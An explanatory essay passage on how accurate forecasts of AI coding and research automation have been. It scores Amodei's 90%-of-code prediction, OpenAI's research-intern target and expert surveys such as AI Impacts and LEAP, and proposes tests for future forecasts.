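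| Observation | Chance if automation is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if seen | Forecast if tested and not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write nearly all my code | 0.95 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% |
| An agent does well on tasks drawn at random from my whole job | 0.8 | 0.35 | 36% | 7% |
| An agent's choices of experiment pay off as often as a senior colleague's | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% | 11% |
| An agent chose and completed a project that improved a frontier model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |

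A researcher could test for the second in an afternoon a month. They would list everything they did in the past few weeks, including meetings and decisions to drop something, and pick five items at random. They would then ask an agent to do each one, giving it the information they had themselves at the time. Some items will be impossible to hand over. Those count as failures, though the researcher should note whether the agent lacked the ability or just access to the right files.

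The third takes longer but needs little extra work. Before a team chooses its next experiments, an agent and a senior researcher each write down which ones they would run and what they expect to find. The team runs some from both lists without knowing who suggested which, and scores them when the results come in. If the team ran only the suggestions people liked, it would learn how well the agent agrees with people, but might miss cases where the agent was right and they were wrong.

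Researchers can also record why they step in, because an agent that stops to ask for a password needs a different fix from one that misreads a result or pursues a pointless question. If total interventions halve in six months but those caused by poor judgement stay the same, agents have become more convenient without getting much closer to replacing researchers. A fall in interventions caused by poor judgement is a good reason to expect automation sooner, as long as a full check of some randomly chosen results shows that people haven't just stopped looking for mistakes.

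## How accurate have forecasts by heavy users been?

Few forecasts can be checked yet, but so far people at the labs have tended to expect AI to take over coding somewhat too early, while most outsiders have expected progress in coding and mathematics to come much later than it did. The labs therefore have the better record on what AI can do, but this is little evidence about their forecasts of research automation, which can't be checked yet. Almost none of the studies recorded how much the forecasters used coding agents, so this comparison is based on where they worked instead.

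### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US think tank that AI would soon write 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines for these forecasts were September 2025 and March 2026.

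Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast failed badly. Eleven months after the first deadline, Amplifying found that 21% of the public GitHub pull requests it sampled carried an agent's mark, although that count misses unmarked AI code. In autumn 2025, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast as a claim about everyone's code, and Claude began its answer by giving it an F.

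Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research read the forecast more generously, as covering only code merged at Anthropic. He still judged in October 2025 that it had failed, because AI was writing only about half of that code. He thought AI would reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's official figure for May 2026 was over 80%, which the company called conservative, so Greenblatt's estimate may have been right or may also have been slightly early.

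Greenblatt also tried to quantify Amodei's error. Amodei's "three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six, leaving a 35% chance of a miss, which is what happened. A common way to compare two forecasters is to take the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, with each factor of two counting as one bit. Someone who had given an 80% chance of a miss would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Greenblatt guesses that he would have won by a little over one bit, but he hadn't given a full forecast beforehand, and one event is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

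Amodei's twelve-month forecast is harder to score because it used the word "may", which is compatible with almost any probability. Two months after that deadline, up to a fifth of Anthropic's merged lines still couldn't be traced to Claude. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had put the date in his calendar expecting to laugh, but in *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that Amodei was "only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile".

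Amodei has judged his own forecasts more favorably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code and suggested that critics were wrong to call the forecast false. Greenblatt points out that 70% is very different from 90%. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he might not have predicted the direction code took. An error of a year or two is large for a forecast that looks only two or three years ahead.

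In the same week, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, offered a rival forecast that AI would write "more like 20-30% of the code" (Fortune, 2025), but he gave no deadline. AI's share of Google's code had already passed 25% the previous October and reached 75% in April 2026, so his figure was far too low for the leading technology companies. It may have been closer than Amodei's for all the world's code.

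### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal" (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025).

eWeek later described Altman as having predicted these dates, but they were targets. A prediction says how likely something is, whereas a target says what a company is trying to do. A company can sensibly aim for something that it has only a 30% chance of achieving, and missing it wouldn't show bad judgement. Hitting it wouldn't show good judgement either, unless the company had said beforehand how likely that was.

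On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met. The definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction and sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI's agents hadn't qualified even by October if an intern has to finish most tasks of a few hours without help, but they probably had if it only has to finish some longer tasks with help. Altman had also spoken of running the system on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI), which the September declaration doesn't mention.

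The 2028 target has a similar problem. OpenAI now says it is building an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". If that supervision is extensive, OpenAI could hit its target while people still do a good deal of the research.

### What outsiders expected

The longest series of forecasts comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and some worked in industry.

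Around 250 people estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could make AI do the task within a year if it chose to. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that the task would be feasible.

| Task, without further human input | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune an open-source language model so that it improves on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 | Feasible by early 2026, when Karpathy's agent ran 700 training experiments in two days |
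| Build a payment-processing website from a specification | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible, given the software tasks that agents now finish |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | 2035 | No clear test |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 2042 | No clear test |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Very probably feasible in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Happened in 2026, with some room for dispute about human input |

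The dates in the two coding forecasts were only a little too late, but those in the mathematical ones were too late by about two decades. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Strictly, the survey asked about AI working alone. But Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems that OpenAI had released in October came from an unreleased model that mostly received a single prompt per problem.

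The two tasks closest to AI research are also the hardest to check. A paper has to be good enough that a leading conference could accept it, and reviewers often disagree about that. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, while the survey's version would get no help beyond one sentence describing the question.

Researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability at fixed dates, the implied answer was 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations. With gaps that large, it isn't clear which forecast to use when judging the researchers' accuracy.

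The forecast for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, after moving one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but coding agents were not yet in daily use. Published researchers can therefore change their forecasts a lot without the daily experience of coding agents that lab engineers have now.

Other panels also underestimated AI progress. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* reports that AI specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The participants were too optimistic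 about some other technologies, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity and carbon capture to advance faster than they did.

Outsiders have also made forecasts that were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an academic who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Simon had more first-hand experience of AI than almost anyone else at the time. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave later dates than in the 2022 survey for 11 of the 32 tasks that both covered.

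### Comparing industry with academia

The best recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of them, including computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. Just over half of the computer scientists were professors. Differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant, although the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of frontier labs did.

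This seems to conflict with Field and colleagues' interviews, in which lab researchers were more confident about research automation than academics. But LEAP's industry group includes people outside frontier labs, and its first surveys mostly covered AI's abilities and effects on society. Lab researchers could agree with professors about benchmark scores and still disagree about research automation.

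LEAP's forecasts have also tended to be too cautious:

- **Mathematics.** In August and September 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical questions listed in 2000) by 2027, and 20% by 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) found that all groups gave similar answers. One expert cited the president of the institute behind the prizes, who had said "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. By late November 2026 OpenAI had published partial results on two of them, according to a Yam News report on the seven problems.
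- **Hard coding problems.** In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a difficult set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% almost immediately, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.
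- **Longer software tasks.** In spring 2026 the median expert thought that by December AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes.

Even people who follow the labs closely underestimated that last result. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written about a month earlier, Greenblatt guessed that the best models inside the labs were at a bit under two hours. He was estimating what existing models could do rather than forecasting, and he knew that Mythos was in development.

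In November 2025, the crowd on Metaculus, a site where anyone can forecast, put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem at 38% (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). The question has no deadline like LEAP's of 2027, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly.

### Does being right about coding carry over to research?

A forecaster who has been right about coding should get some trust on how fast AI's abilities will improve, but less on when research will run without people. Amodei drew this distinction in his talk, saying that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but didn't say when. So even if his forecast about code had been exactly right, it wouldn't have shown whether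 he was right about these other tasks.

Greenblatt expected rapid progress in coding but much slower progress towards full automation. When he predicted that AI would soon write 90% of Anthropic's code, his median date for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032. People impressed by his forecast about code would have no reason to infer that full automation was close.

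Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions that had been resolved and views on long-term risks such as human extinction. Identifying the most accurate participants therefore wouldn't have helped anyone choose between long-term views. Accurate short-term forecasters may still be better at long-term forecasts, but nobody can check this until the long-term answers are known.

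Forecasters can also disagree about what AI's abilities imply, even when they agree on what AI can do. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute because people were still drawing very different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's ability to do research. The pilot asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate if AI achieved various hypothetical results.

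Suppose research automation by 2029 requires agents to master engineering by 2028 and then learn research judgement within a year. A forecaster gives the first step a 50% chance and the second a 30% chance if the first happens, for a total of 15%. Hearing that a colleague at a lab has an excellent record of forecasting progress in coding might raise the first figure to 80%. The total would rise to only 24%, because that record is not evidence of how quickly agents will learn research judgement.

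### Why the record is hard to interpret

If heavy users' forecasts came true 70% of the time and light users' 50%, it would take about 90 independent forecasts from each group to detect the difference reliably. Only a handful can be checked so far, and they aren't independent, because one year of unusually fast progress makes everyone who predicted fast progress look right, whatever their reasons were. Progress has been unusually fast over the past year or so, which makes the labs' forecasts look better than they otherwise would.

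Lab leaders can also influence the outcomes they forecast. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's staff may use AI as much as possible partly to test their own product, which would raise the share of code that AI writes. Labs can delay outcomes too. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026 to tighten security, and Kahn reports that its chief scientist hopes the whole industry will slow down. If OpenAI missed its 2028 target because it chose to slow down, that wouldn't prove sceptics of the technology right.

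People also remember striking forecasts better than dull ones. Amodei's forecast of 90% got at least three public assessments, while Krishna's forecast of 20–30% got much less attention. One remedy is to grade every forecast. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists all 69 graded predictions from an annual report by investors: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% if partial hits count as half. But a high score isn't the goal in itself, since anyone could get one by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

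Harsh grading can discourage people from making forecasts, which makes the record worse. Greenblatt worried that his own criticism of Amodei might do this, and he made a point of praising company leaders who make specific short-term predictions. Amodei's reluctance to admit the error troubled him more than the error itself.

### Forecasts still to be tested

Several forecasts will come due over the next few years.

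| Forecaster | Forecast or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI is unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability | By the start of 2028 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Median of mid-2028 |
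| LEAP, spring 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Median of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts |

Anthropic's forecast is the first due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes it from the company's advice to the US government and explains why Greenblatt doubts it. AI's results in mathematics this year make the forecast look less far-fetched, but "most disciplines" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it has come true. Amodei was also less definite at the think tank that month, where he gave it two, three or "maybe four years", with 70–80% confidence. If such AI hasn't arrived by spring 2027, the company's forecast will have failed, but Amodei's could still come true.

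The month-long tasks in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) would be a good test of rapid progress in engineering. Kokotajlo's milestone in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) would be harder to observe, because no company is likely to face the choice that defines it. In that update, he brought his median forward from late 2029 after seeing results from new models. He works outside the labs, so early dates don't come only from lab staff.

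None of these forecasts directly compares heavy users with light ones. METR's survey comes closer, because it recorded respondents' AI use and asked them to forecast their value gain for March 2027 (the median was 2.5x), but METR would have to rely on self-reports again to score those forecasts. A better test would ask lab researchers and academics how often they use agents and what share of two-to-four-hour research tasks OpenAI's agents will complete unaided in October 2027. OpenAI already publishes this figure, which was 46% in October 2026. It would need to commit now to one method of measurement and let outsiders check the tasks, since researchers could otherwise raise the score by delegating easier work.
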